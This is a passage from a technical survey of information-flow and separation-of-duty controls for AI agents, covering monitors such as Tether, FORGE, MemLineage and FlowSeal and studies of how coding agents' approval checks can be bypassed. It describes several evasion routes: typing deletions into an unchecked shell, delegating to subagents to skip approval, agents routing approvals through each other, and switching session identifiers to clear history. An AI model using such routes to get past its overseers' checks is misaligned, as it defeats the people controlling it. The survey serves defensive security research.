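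The write rule uses the same record of past access as the read rule, so User A still can't write to Bank A's files after losing access to Oil Company A's files. Likewise, an agent's past access under S must still restrict it after it loses S.

### Can a lattice of labels express the policy?

A lattice is an ordered set of labels in which any two labels have a least upper bound, the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both. That makes it the right label for data that combines two sources. The Bell-LaPadula model, the military scheme of fixed clearances, uses such a lattice.

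Brewer and Nash claimed that Bell-LaPadula could not correctly represent their policy, because it could not both let analysts choose a company freely and stop them from reading about its competitors. If an administrator gives each analyst a fixed clearance for one company per group, the analysts lose that choice. If the clearances cover every company, nothing stops an analyst from reading about two competitors.

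Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disagreed, and also thought the write rule was too strict to use. Under that rule, an analyst who has read about one company can write only to that company's files, and can't even post a public notice, while one who has read about two companies can't write anything. A system that worked this way would be almost read-only.

Sandhu thinks the mistake was treating people and the programs that act for them as the same thing. A computer can stop a Trojan horse from misusing an honest user's access, but it can't stop a dishonest consultant from telephoning a newspaper. The write rule therefore needs to restrict each running program, not the person.

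His lattice gives every file a label with one entry for each group of competitors. With two groups, banks and oil companies, the label [1, ⊥] means that a file contains information about Bank 1 and, since ⊥ means "none", about no oil company. A file labeled [⊥, ⊥] is public. Information may flow from one file to another if the second file's label includes every company in the first's, such as from [1, ⊥] to [1, 1]. Combining [1, ⊥] with [2, ⊥] would mix information about two competing banks, so the result is a top label that no user or program may have.

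The labels work as follows for a consultant called Jane:

1. Jane starts at [⊥, ⊥]. When she reads about Bank 1, her label rises to [1, ⊥]. When she reads about Oil Company 1, it rises to [1, 1]. It never falls.
2. If she asks to read about Bank 2, her label would have to rise to the top label, so the system refuses.
3. Each time she logs in, she chooses any label up to her own. With the label [1, 1], she can choose [⊥, ⊥], [1, ⊥], [⊥, 1] or [1, 1].
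4. Every program she runs in that session has the label she chose, and it can't change. A program can read files at or below its label and write files at or above it.

Jane can therefore log in at [1, ⊥] and write a report on Bank 1, even though she has also read about an oil company. A Trojan horse in that session can't leak the oil company's secrets because it can't read them.

Sandhu concluded that he had refuted the claim about Bell-LaPadula. His programs do obey its two rules, but Jane's rising label records what she has read, so it serves the same purpose as the access matrix. Brewer and Nash were right that fixed clearances alone aren't enough, but a lattice can express the policy if the user's label can rise, as Sandhu argued.

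An AI agent has to count as one of Jane's programs rather than as Jane herself. Jane still remembers the oil company when she logs in at [1, ⊥], and the scheme trusts her not to write about it. Nobody can trust a language model this way while its context may contain hostile text. Its user could still have it work on private contracts in one context and write to outsiders in another, each with a fixed label. This is safe only if nothing, including long-term memory, carries private text from one context to the other.

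### Tracking labels step by step

Fixed labels require someone to decide in advance what each context may read. The alternative is to let the context's label rise as the agent works. Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in November 2026, does this for agents that run shell commands.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives each label two parts. The first is a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret), and the second marks the data as Trusted or Untrusted. These correspond to S and U in the office agent.

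The monitor stores a label *T* for the agent's context and a label *σ*(*r*) for the content of each file or network address *r*. The symbol ⊔ means "take the least upper bound", so Public ⊔ Sensitive is Sensitive. The main updates are:

| Action | Context label afterwards | File label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read file *r* | *T* ⊔ *σ*(*r*) | Unchanged |
| Write to file *r* | Unchanged | *σ*(*r*) ⊔ *T* |
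| Copy file *s* to file *d* | Unchanged | *σ*(*d*) becomes *σ*(*s*), plus any label on *d*'s folder |
| Upload file *r* | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Reading brings data into the context, so the context takes on the file's label. Writing may put anything from the context into a file, so the file takes on the context's label. Copying puts data in another file without bringing it into the context, so only the destination's label changes. Uploading changes no labels, but the monitor checks them before allowing it.

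Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with a company inventory, labelled Sensitive, and a status report, labelled Public. The agent may upload public files to GitHub's server but not sensitive ones. It runs three commands:

| Command | Context label | Report's label when the command starts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Public | Allow |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Public | Public | Allow; the report becomes Sensitive |
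| Upload the report | Public | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the command alone would have to allow both or deny both. The labels also carry over through intermediate files, so if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file into the report, the report still becomes Sensitive. But a history rule in Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each number of copies. With labels, the agent can still copy a public template to another file and upload it.

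Even if access to the inventory were withdrawn after the second command, the report would still be Sensitive, and the monitor would still deny the upload.

If the agent reads the inventory instead of copying it, the context becomes Sensitive. The full policy checks the context's label together with the file's, so it blocks every later upload to an outside server, even of the public template. The restriction lasts as long as the agent keeps that context label, and none of Tether's 11 actions lowers it.

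The policy in Tether's tests is stricter than the office agent's rule because it stops Sensitive data from leaving even if the agent has read nothing untrusted. The policy language can also express the office agent's rule. The monitor would combine the labels of the context and the file, then deny an outside upload only if the result was both Untrusted and at least Sensitive.

### How Tether works out what a command did

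A shell command's name isn't enough to determine everything the command will do. A Python script, for example, may open many files and contact several servers. Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds any network requests. If the policy allows everything the command tried to do, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

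Tether infers data flow from these records cautiously. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a copy, even if the program wrote something unrelated. If the program prints to the screen, Tether assumes the model has seen every file the program read.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of their 24-rule test policy in the proof assistant Lean. One property is that Sensitive data can reach only local addresses and the application's own services, however many steps the agent takes. The proofs assume that Tether has inferred each action correctly. The researchers tested that assumption by having another model try to get around the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed gaps in the tracing.

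The proofs also depend on the initial labels. In the test policy, a file that matches no labelling rule starts as Public and Trusted, so Tether won't protect a secret file that the administrator forgot to label.

### How well Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering in realistic production environments. Both contain benign runs, in which an agent does only its assigned task, and adversarial runs, in which it also pursues a harmful one.

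| Benchmark | Adversarial runs blocked | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

On the same runs, the reviewing model from Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the adversarial runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the benign ones with its default rules. When it was given Tether's policy in writing, it wrongly blocked 3.5% of the benign runs, less than Tether's overall 4.7%, but caught only 89.2% of the adversarial ones.

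These figures cover only "in-scope" runs, in which every action happened in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can model. This excludes three important groups:

- **Background processes and databases.** Tether's tracing ends when the foreground command does, and it doesn't follow data through database queries. It can detect that an agent is using either one and then block it or ask the user.
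- **Harm that breaks no flow rule.** An agent may make a malicious change to code that it has permission to edit. Labels can't distinguish this from a good change.
- **Runs that the researchers couldn't reproduce,** for example because they couldn't imitate an outside service.

Of the replayable out-of-scope runs, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena required a judgement about content, which no monitor of this kind can make. Tether could stop a further 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by banning background processes and database access, but many legitimate tasks also need those.

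The comparison with auto mode favours Tether because the researchers chose runs that Tether can model. They also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so a new deployment might produce more false alarms. For the office agent, the most relevant gap is databases, because many companies keep their private data there.

### Tracing where an action came from

A context label records only that the agent has read something private or untrusted. A monitor can be more selective if it records which earlier events may have influenced each action.

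*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that builds a graph of the agent's activity. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with an arrow to every later event that may depend on it. Before the agent acts, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have influenced the action.

The administrator writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language in which rules can refer to themselves. An event counts as untrusted if it is an untrusted input, or if it depends on an event that counts as untrusted. A similar rule covers private data. One more rule then expresses the office agent's policy:

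```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

This rule denies action *a* if it sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and depends on private data. Withdrawing S doesn't change the result, because permissions don't appear in the rule and the arrow from the contract to the message remains.

In a small test, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained hostile instructions. With only a written warning against leaking data, it leaked secret files in all five trials. With a rule like this one, it leaked nothing and still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

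For an agent with a single context, the graph gives little more detail than a context label. FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything in the conversation so far, because nobody can tell which parts the model used. The graph is more useful when several agents work separately, since a private file that one agent read doesn't affect another agent's messages unless data passed between them.

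FORGE can also be more selective by checking where an action's details came from. Palumbo and colleagues wrote rules that do this for AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The rules check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so they can allow a payment the user requested even after the agent has read untrusted text.

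The researchers compared these provenance rules with a context-label policy from FIDES, an earlier system. They tested a GPT-4o agent in five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 runs under attack. In the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each set of tool results, a simple defence built into AgentDojo:

| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | User's tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
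|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime monitor | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Context labels | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The provenance rules allowed nearly twice as many harmless tasks as the context labels did, with about the same security. They still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could complete without a monitor. The attacks that succeeded without a forbidden tool call did so because FORGE didn't check the agent's final reply to the user.

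Part of the gap between the two policies arises because the context-label policy forbids any consequential action once the context contains untrusted text, even if the agent has read nothing private. The office agent's rule would block less because it applies only after both U and S.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if it detects every relevant action and dependency. If it records a dependency that doesn't exist, it may block a harmless action, but if it misses a real one, it may allow a leak. The guarantee doesn't cover code that opens its own network connection without using the tools or libraries that FORGE monitors.

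### Labels on long-term memory

Long-term memory is harder to track because the agent rewrites what it stores. If the agent saves a summary of a supplier's document and retrieves it in a later session, the summary looks like the agent's own note.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, address this by giving each memory entry a signed record of who wrote it and which earlier entries influenced it. The record also contains one of four trust levels, from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside. A separate method, such as a second language model, scores how much each earlier entry, or parent, influenced the new one. If *w*(*p*, *c*) is the influence of parent *p* on new entry *c*, and *τ* is a threshold, then:

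trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

Higher numbers mean less trust, so a new entry is only as trusted as the least trusted parent that influenced it. The system refuses any sensitive action that relies on an entry descended from an outside source, but the agent can still use that entry to answer ordinary questions.

Ouyang and Hou tested this with a scripted agent that summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. The summary had a valid signature in the user's name, so a system that checked only signatures treated it as trusted and let the resulting email go out. MemLineage kept the summary's link to the outside document and blocked the email. In trials with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage.

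The untrusted label can be lost over a long chain of summaries. If the influence score starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each further step, it is about 0.22 at the fifth step. This is below a threshold of 0.3, so the summary at that step has no influential parent, and the system treats it as trusted by default. A lower threshold keeps the label for more steps. The safest setting counts everything the agent retrieved as a full influence, but it also labels more harmless entries as untrusted.

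MemLineage tracks only untrusted sources. Ouyang and Hou leave leaks of private memories to other defences, so the system would not detect that the office agent's saved notes came from a contract. The same record of parents could also carry a privacy label. The office agent needs both the untrusted-source label and the privacy label to detect the combination after S has been withdrawn.

### Do labels spread until nothing can be sent?

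The main objection to labels is that they only ever become more restrictive. A long-running agent reads many things, and one sensitive file is enough to label its whole context as sensitive. Every file the agent then writes gets the same label, and so does any other agent that reads one of those files. Eventually almost nothing is allowed to leave the system.

Context labels cut the completion of harmless tasks on AgentDojo from 83.7% to 33.2%. Ouyang and Hou tested a similar policy on 13 sensitive actions with both trusted and untrusted text in the context, and it allowed none of them. In Tether's tests, 17 of the 74 false alarms came from commands such as a text search across the whole disk. The search opened secret files, so Tether treated the agent as having read them and blocked its next actions.

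One reply is that agents often don't need to read the data they handle. Under Tether's rules, the office agent could copy a hundred contracts into an archive without reading them and still send public material afterwards, because its context would stay Public. This doesn't help when the task is to summarise a contract or answer a question about it. For those tasks, the agent could read the contract in a separate context, as in Sandhu's scheme, so the contract's label doesn't affect its other work.

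More detailed rules also help. For the same 13 actions, Ouyang and Hou tried a policy that checks the source of each important detail. For instance, a payment's recipient may come from a trusted bill but not from a stranger's note. If the stranger's details had replaced the bill's, the system restored the bill's details. Under this policy, the system completed 9 of the 13 actions and blocked every detail the attacker had supplied.

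The remaining response is controlled release, or declassification, in which something outside the agent allows particular data to leave despite its label. Brewer and Nash's sanitized dataset, which everyone could read, was an early form of this. They assumed that data could be sanitized, and noted that this works only if there is enough data to hide which company each item came from. Tether has no release action because its test policy didn't need one, though Sistla and colleagues say one would be easy to add.

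Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, built controlled release into a system called FlowSeal. Code outside the agent intercepts every message or shared document and decides as follows:

1. If the owner of the data has approved the recipient, the code allows the message. If the owner has banned the recipient, the code blocks it.
2. For any other recipient, the code checks whether the agent has read protected records. If it has, a separate language model compares those records with the proposed message.
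3. This checker sees only the records and the message, not the agent's conversation. It answers "safe" if nothing in the message comes from the records, and "blocked" otherwise.
4. If the message is blocked, the agent can ask the owner to approve the release.

Under this scheme, the office agent could read a contract and then confirm a meeting with an outsider, because the confirmation reveals nothing from the contract. A context label alone would block the confirmation. The agent could also quote the contract to the supplier once its owner agreed.

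Across three benchmarks and eight kinds of attempt to extract private information, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. The agent completed 72.4% of benign tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. The benign tasks involved general advice and didn't require private information, so they are a fair test of whether labels block unrelated work, but they don't show how well the agent can share private data when it is supposed to.

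Shim and colleagues proved that protected data can reach an unapproved recipient only if the checker makes a mistake. The checker is a language model, so the guarantee is weaker than one based on labels alone. They also excluded prompt injection from their study. For the office agent, a hostile web page could influence the wording of the message the checker reads. The operator would need to test the checker on messages written to deceive it before letting it override a label, or else leave the decision to a person.

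## Who counts as the same agent across sessions and subagents?

A history rule checks only the combinations of actions that appear in the same record. Suppose the office agent reads a web page and a contract in one session, then sends the message in a new session with an empty history. Neither session's record contains the forbidden combination. The same problem arises when the actions are split between an agent and a subagent with its own record. To prevent this, one record has to cover all the sessions and subagents that can pass text to one another.

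### The user or the process

Brewer and Nash faced this problem in their Chinese Wall policy, which lets an analyst read about only one company in each group of competitors. They insisted that the record of past access belong to the user, defined as a human being, and not to each pairing of a user with a process (a running program). Otherwise an analyst could read about Oil Company A in one program and Oil Company B in another, and neither program's record would show a conflict.

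Programs can still have their own limits. In Brewer and Nash's full model, a user may run only certain programs, and each program may open only certain files. A request must satisfy these limits as well as the restrictions from the user's history, so an analyst can't remove those restrictions by switching programs.

The record belongs to the person because the person remembers what every program showed. A language model carries nothing from one context window to the next except what the surrounding software saves and reloads, so a separate record for each context is safe if the contexts are isolated. One record per human user would often be too strict. If Ann had one agent browsing the web and another reading contracts, a third agent couldn't send mail for her, even if the three shared no information. The office agent should have one record for each group of contexts that can pass text to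 one another, directly or through shared files and memory.

The choice of unit matters more for agents than for people because software can start a new context in seconds. Brewer and Nash proved that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest group of competitors, so a firm covering five car makers has to hire five. If each context counts as a separate analyst, software can meet that minimum by starting five contexts.

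### Exclusion over a whole business process

A login session is a poor unit for people too. *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, by Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, describes a bank that forbids tellers from auditing. A teller handles cash for most of the year, is promoted to auditor, and then audits the year's cash. Static exclusion doesn't prevent this because the person never has both roles at once, and activation exclusion doesn't work across sessions. Static exclusion is also weak when several organisations assign roles independently, because none of them knows all of a user's roles.

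Their solution ties each rule to a business context, such as an audit period or a single tax refund. No user may activate *m* or more of the listed roles within the same context, however many sessions it takes. The bank's rule is:

MMER({Teller, Auditor}, 2, "Branch=\*, Period=!")

MMER stands for multi-session mutually exclusive roles. The star after "Branch" makes all branches count together, and the exclamation mark makes each audit period count separately. Someone who has handled cash in York therefore can't audit any branch until the next period. If an exclamation mark replaced the star, a teller in one branch could audit another.

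A similar rule covers individual permissions. For a tax refund, one clerk prepares a cheque, two managers approve it, a third manager collects their decisions, and a second clerk issues it. To stop one manager from approving twice, the administrator lists the approval permission twice in a rule with *m* = 2.

For each request it grants under such a rule, the system stores six things:

- the user's ID
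- the roles the user had active
- the operation
- its target
- the business context
- the date and time

When a new request arrives, the system counts how many of the conflicting roles or permissions the user has already used in that context. It denies the request if granting it would bring the total to *m*.

The rule can also name the last step of the business process, such as committing the audit. When someone performs that step, the system deletes the context's records. If the rule names no last step, the records remain until a context containing this one ends or an administrator removes them. Keeping them too long slows the system but doesn't make it less secure.

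Chadwick and colleagues built this into PERMIS, an existing authorisation system. PERMIS keeps the records in memory and rebuilds them from a protected audit log when it restarts. An administrator sets how far back it reads, and if that period is too short, PERMIS could lose history that a rule still depends on.

The office agent could use the same scheme, treating one supplier negotiation as the business context. Every session and subagent working on that negotiation would share a record. Deleting the record is riskier here than at the bank, because a contract remains confidential after the negotiation ends, whereas a former teller can't distort an audit that is already complete. The last step would therefore have to clear the agents' contexts and saved notes along with the record. The agent also shouldn't be able to perform that step by itself, because instructions on a hostile page could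 then get it to finish the task early and start again.

The scheme works only if the same user always has the same ID. Chadwick and colleagues warn that some login systems issue a new ID for each session, and that different organisations may know one person by different IDs. A clerk could then audit undetected under a second ID, unless the organisations link the two IDs.

Deciding which actions belong to the same actor is harder with agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes the same problem in legal liability, where it is hard to establish which AI acted because AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and work in swarms. Giving every subagent its own identity helps investigators trace an action, but enforcing a history rule then requires knowing which identities belong together.

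### Session boundaries in agent systems

In Amazon's AgentCore, the application chooses the session identifier, and AWS warns that a new session begins a new count. The gateway stores history under both the session identifier and the caller's authenticated identity, so two agents that log in as different callers have separate histories even if they send the same identifier. One agent could read the web page and the contract, then pass the text to the other agent to send.

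AWS prevents this split in one common arrangement, where a request goes through the gateway to an agent that AWS hosts. A signed token carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity, so the agent's tool calls count towards the caller's session, as do those of any other hosted agent it calls through the gateway. But the token doesn't carry a session across AWS accounts or Regions, and any outside component in the chain has to forward the token. If the gateway has no authentication, all callers who send the same identifier instead share one history, so what one person reads could block another person's mail.

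AWS recommends a new identifier for each conversation, but an agent can then split a forbidden combination between two conversations. A cautious customer might use one identifier per user to prevent this across that user's conversations. However, if the agent read a web page in one conversation and a contract in another, it couldn't send anything in any of them until a read expired. An identifier per task is a reasonable compromise if all the conversations and subagents in the task use it. An identifier per request disables history rules altogether. Whichever unit the customer chooses, ordinary software should assign the identifiers, because a hijacked agent that could choose its own could clear its record by switching to a new one.

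Meta's Rule of Two counts a fresh context window as a new session. If a session loads notes that an earlier one made from the page and the contract, a developer who checks only its tools, a file reader and a mail tool, will conclude that the rule allows it. But the sources of the notes give the session all three properties, so it breaks the rule. The rule is sound if developers trace notes to their sources, but it gives them no method for doing so, and in practice the combination can be split wherever notes pass from one window to another. A subagent also has its own context window, and its parent's instructions can carry text from the page and the contract into it in the same way.

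*The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock and published by the network company Cloudflare, sets a wider boundary that covers the whole task. All work in one run of a task has the same ceiling on its capabilities. When any of that work is about to receive protected data, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes capabilities from the whole task. The software holds the data back until every enforcement point has confirmed the change, so another part of the task can't send something in the meantime. Nobody, including the user, can restore the lost capabilities during the task.

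Subagents therefore can't split the combination within one task. But each new task starts with a new ceiling, and one user instruction may start several tasks. Silverlock addresses this by controlling what enters a new task. Protected data can enter only as a declared input classified at least as strictly as its source. If the system can't classify an input, including restored memory, the task starts in a restricted state or doesn't run. An attacker would need a wrong classification, an approved output that can carry too much, or a route the software doesn't monitor. Silverlock presents a reference architecture with a worked example but no test results.

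Silverlock leaves open what to do when one agent serves several people. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. If the agent summarises a document for Alice and then answers Bob from the same context, it may leak the figures. The operator can isolate the work for each person or limit the agent to what everyone is allowed to see, but either choice removes much of the benefit of a shared agent.

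### Which agents can act alone?

A settings page doesn't always show how many principals an action needs. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) determines this number for three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. It examines 599 outcomes, from opening a file of passwords to deploying software, each under 13 configurations.

For every outcome, the researchers looked for the smallest sufficient groups of principals. A group is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome together, and smallest if removing any one member would make it insufficient. If a bank's case handler can pay a client directly, the group is {handler}. If a reviewer must approve the payment, it is {handler, reviewer}. Any route to the outcome counts, so blocking one tool changes nothing if another tool does the same job.

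Chen and colleagues read the source code of fixed versions of the products and carried out the operations in test environments, supplying the approvals themselves. The table gives the number of outcomes by how many principals each one needs:

| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
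| OpenCode Build | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini Default, model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 |
| Gemini Yolo, model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 |
| Gemini Plan, model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 |

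Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to those the system can already reach. It mainly removes the second principal, who is the user in Ask mode and a reviewing model called Guardian in Auto mode. The share of outcomes that the assistant can reach alone rises from 53% to 100%.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the assistant's file-editing tool, but the assistant can still edit files through the shell or delegate the edit to a subagent that has the tool. Plan and Build therefore reach the same 537 outcomes, all without involving the user. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, leaving only 76 outcomes.

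Checks on individual commands can also be bypassed. In Ask and Auto modes, Codex requires approval for a forced file deletion. But the assistant can open a shell without approval and type the deletion there, and Codex doesn't check that input. The assistant can therefore delete files in the workspace without approval, but not files outside it, because the sandbox blocks the shell from reaching them. OpenCode has a similar gap and no sandbox, so its assistant can also delete files outside the workspace. Chen and colleagues reported these findings to both projects in September 2026.

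An undiscovered route could only reduce the number of principals an outcome needs, so the real separation may be weaker than the table shows. The study also gives every outcome equal weight and doesn't estimate how likely or harmful each one is.

### Copying authority or dividing it

Adding an agent to a system can result in authority replication, where the new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone. It can also have the opposite effect, authority separation, where the two agents can now act only together.

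Chen and colleagues distinguish the two with a score for each principal. For each outcome, the principal gets 1/*d*, where *d* is the size of the smallest sufficient group in which it is needed, or 0 if there is no such group. The score is the average over all 599 outcomes. In Ask mode, the Codex assistant reaches 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user:

(318 × 1 + 279 × ½) / 599 = 0.764

Codex replicates an agent when it starts a subagent. The subagent inherits the same permissions, so it also scores 0.764, and the first assistant's score doesn't change. Adding a reviewing model to Gemini's Yolo mode is an example of separation. The assistant's score falls from 0.916 to 0.468 because it now needs the reviewer for nearly everything.

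Delegating to a subagent can remove an approval check. OpenCode's main agent needs the user's approval before it can use its ordinary reading tool to open a .env file, which often contains passwords. Its Explore subagent can use the same tool to open the file without approval.

A reviewer can add authority too. Codex's Guardian has a "read-only" profile, but it has its own shell and can cause 134 of the outcomes alone. Most of these are reads, but in one test it undid uncommitted changes to a database through a connection that was already open. A reviewer that only has to approve or reject requests shouldn't have such tools.

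The 599 outcomes are single results rather than combinations, but the method would also work for the office agent, with "a contract reaches an outsider" as the outcome. Suppose a parent agent has U and S, and its subagent has only X. Neither can leak the contract alone, so the smallest group that can leak it has two members, and the design counts as separation. Yet if the subagent sends whatever its parent writes without checking it, an attacker needs to hijack only the parent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit because they count every reviewer as a separate principal, however independent or careful it is.

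According to an industry analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other", which a human cannot do. Jing puts the decision in a fixed program outside the model, which agents can't persuade. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% of the time under the full design, which also wrongly denied 11.1% of harmless tasks. The sandbox alone lowered the attack success rate from 30.8% to 7.7%. Jing excluded collusion between agents, so these figures don't measure how well the design handles approvals that agents route through one another.

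*L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that extend themselves. The software enforces some divisions. An agent may grant permissions to its children but never to itself, and an agent that prepares a letter can't deliver it. Other divisions are optional patterns. In one, a builder without network access produces a program that it can't run, and a second agent runs the program but can't change it. The ban on self-granted permissions would not be enough for the office agent. If a parent with U and S could create a child with X and tell it what to send, the parent wouldn't need X itself.

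### Are two copies of a model two principals?

Separation of duty relies on a second person who might refuse. If both principals are instances of the same language model, anything that misleads one may also mislead the other.

The best measurements of this come from arithmetic-style guesses rather than security decisions. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. For answers from different models it was 0.591. If *N* answers have correlation *ρ*, they are worth this many independent ones:

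*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Thirty copies of a model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers. The formula gives 1.05 for two copies and 1.26 for two different models. Letting the copies debate cut their disagreement by 93% but did not change their shared error.

The same data also contain evidence for independence between copies. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between copies, with correlations from −0.010 to 0.032. The copies behave like separate draws from one distribution. A second copy will therefore rarely catch a disguised request that reliably fools the model, but it may well catch a missed request of a kind the model catches only some of the time.

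Models can be inconsistent in their security judgments. Jing asked three models to judge 150 proposed actions five times each and told them to require approval for anything dangerous. Depending on the model, repeated runs on the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. A second copy of a model would therefore sometimes disagree with the first, but an attacker can exploit the same inconsistency by trying again after a refusal. The models also allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations overall.

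Using a different company's model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect among their small models, so it is uncertain how much changing developers helps. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, for code review, a different model is useful only if it has an external standard to check against. For the office agent, that standard could be a list of approved recipients.

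None of these studies measured whether two models fall for the same hostile text. For that threat, what each instance has read matters more than what the instances have in common. A copy that never sees the hostile page can't obey it, while two unrelated models may both be hijacked if they read it. A LessWrong post, *different senses in which two ais can be the same*, similarly suggests treating one model as two agents if it has learned to behave differently in two kinds of context, such as writing code and criticising it. This works only if the model can tell the contexts apart.

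Two copies can therefore count as two principals when fixed software controls what passes between them. One copy might read the supplier's page and return only a price and a delivery date, while the other reads the contract and writes the reply. If the first copy can pass on free text, that text can include the hostile instructions, so the two copies should share one history. When both copies read the same message and vote on whether to send it, the second vote adds little, so a person or a fixed rule should make the final decision.

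## Can the combination be predicted before the task runs?

A program can predict whether an agent could ever complete a forbidden combination if the number of agents and capabilities is fixed. It checks every state that the rules for granting and withdrawing permissions can produce. The office agent has at most 64 such states. If agents can create more agents without limit, no program can give the right answer for every set of rules.

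The monitors described so far act only when the agent requests something. An administrator can find dangerous rules before any task relies on them by checking whether some sequence of permitted changes could give a principal a right it shouldn't have. Researchers call this the safety question. Checking separation of duty at a single moment is already coNP-complete in general, and the safety question also covers every later moment.

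### The general question has no algorithm

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled permissions as a grid with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object.

Commands change the grid. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another program the right to read the file.

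A right leaks if a command adds it to a cell that didn't already contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, run from a given starting grid, can leak a particular right. Owners can always give their own rights away, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the grid before asking this question.

The question is about a single right, but it can also cover a combination. We can add a command that tests whether the agent has U (read untrusted content), S (read private data) and X (send externally), and enters a right called "alarm" if it has all three. The agent can hold the combination exactly when "alarm" can leak. To also catch an agent that swaps one permission for another and never holds all three at once, we can make each use of U, S or X leave a permanent mark and have the command test for the marks instead.

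Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every grid and set of commands. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each cell becomes a subject, and each symbol becomes a right that the subject has to itself. Suppose the tape contains W, X, Y and Z (here X is just a symbol), and the machine is in state *q* with its head on the second cell:

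| Subject | Rights to itself | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | W | *s*₂ |
| *s*₂ | X, *q* | *s*₃ |
| *s*₃ | Y | *s*₄ |
| *s*₄ | Z, end | None |

If the machine's next move is to write Y, enter state *p* and go left, a command replaces X with Y and deletes *q* in the second row, then adds *p* to the first row. When the head moves past the last cell, another command creates a new subject, gives it the rights for a blank cell, and moves the "end" marker to it.

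The right for the machine's final state therefore leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary right will leak.

It may still be possible to verify a particular system despite this result. Harrison and colleagues compare it with ambiguity in grammars, which no algorithm can detect in every case, although people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are unambiguous. But for some fixed sets of commands, no algorithm works for every starting grid.

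### Restrictions that make it answerable

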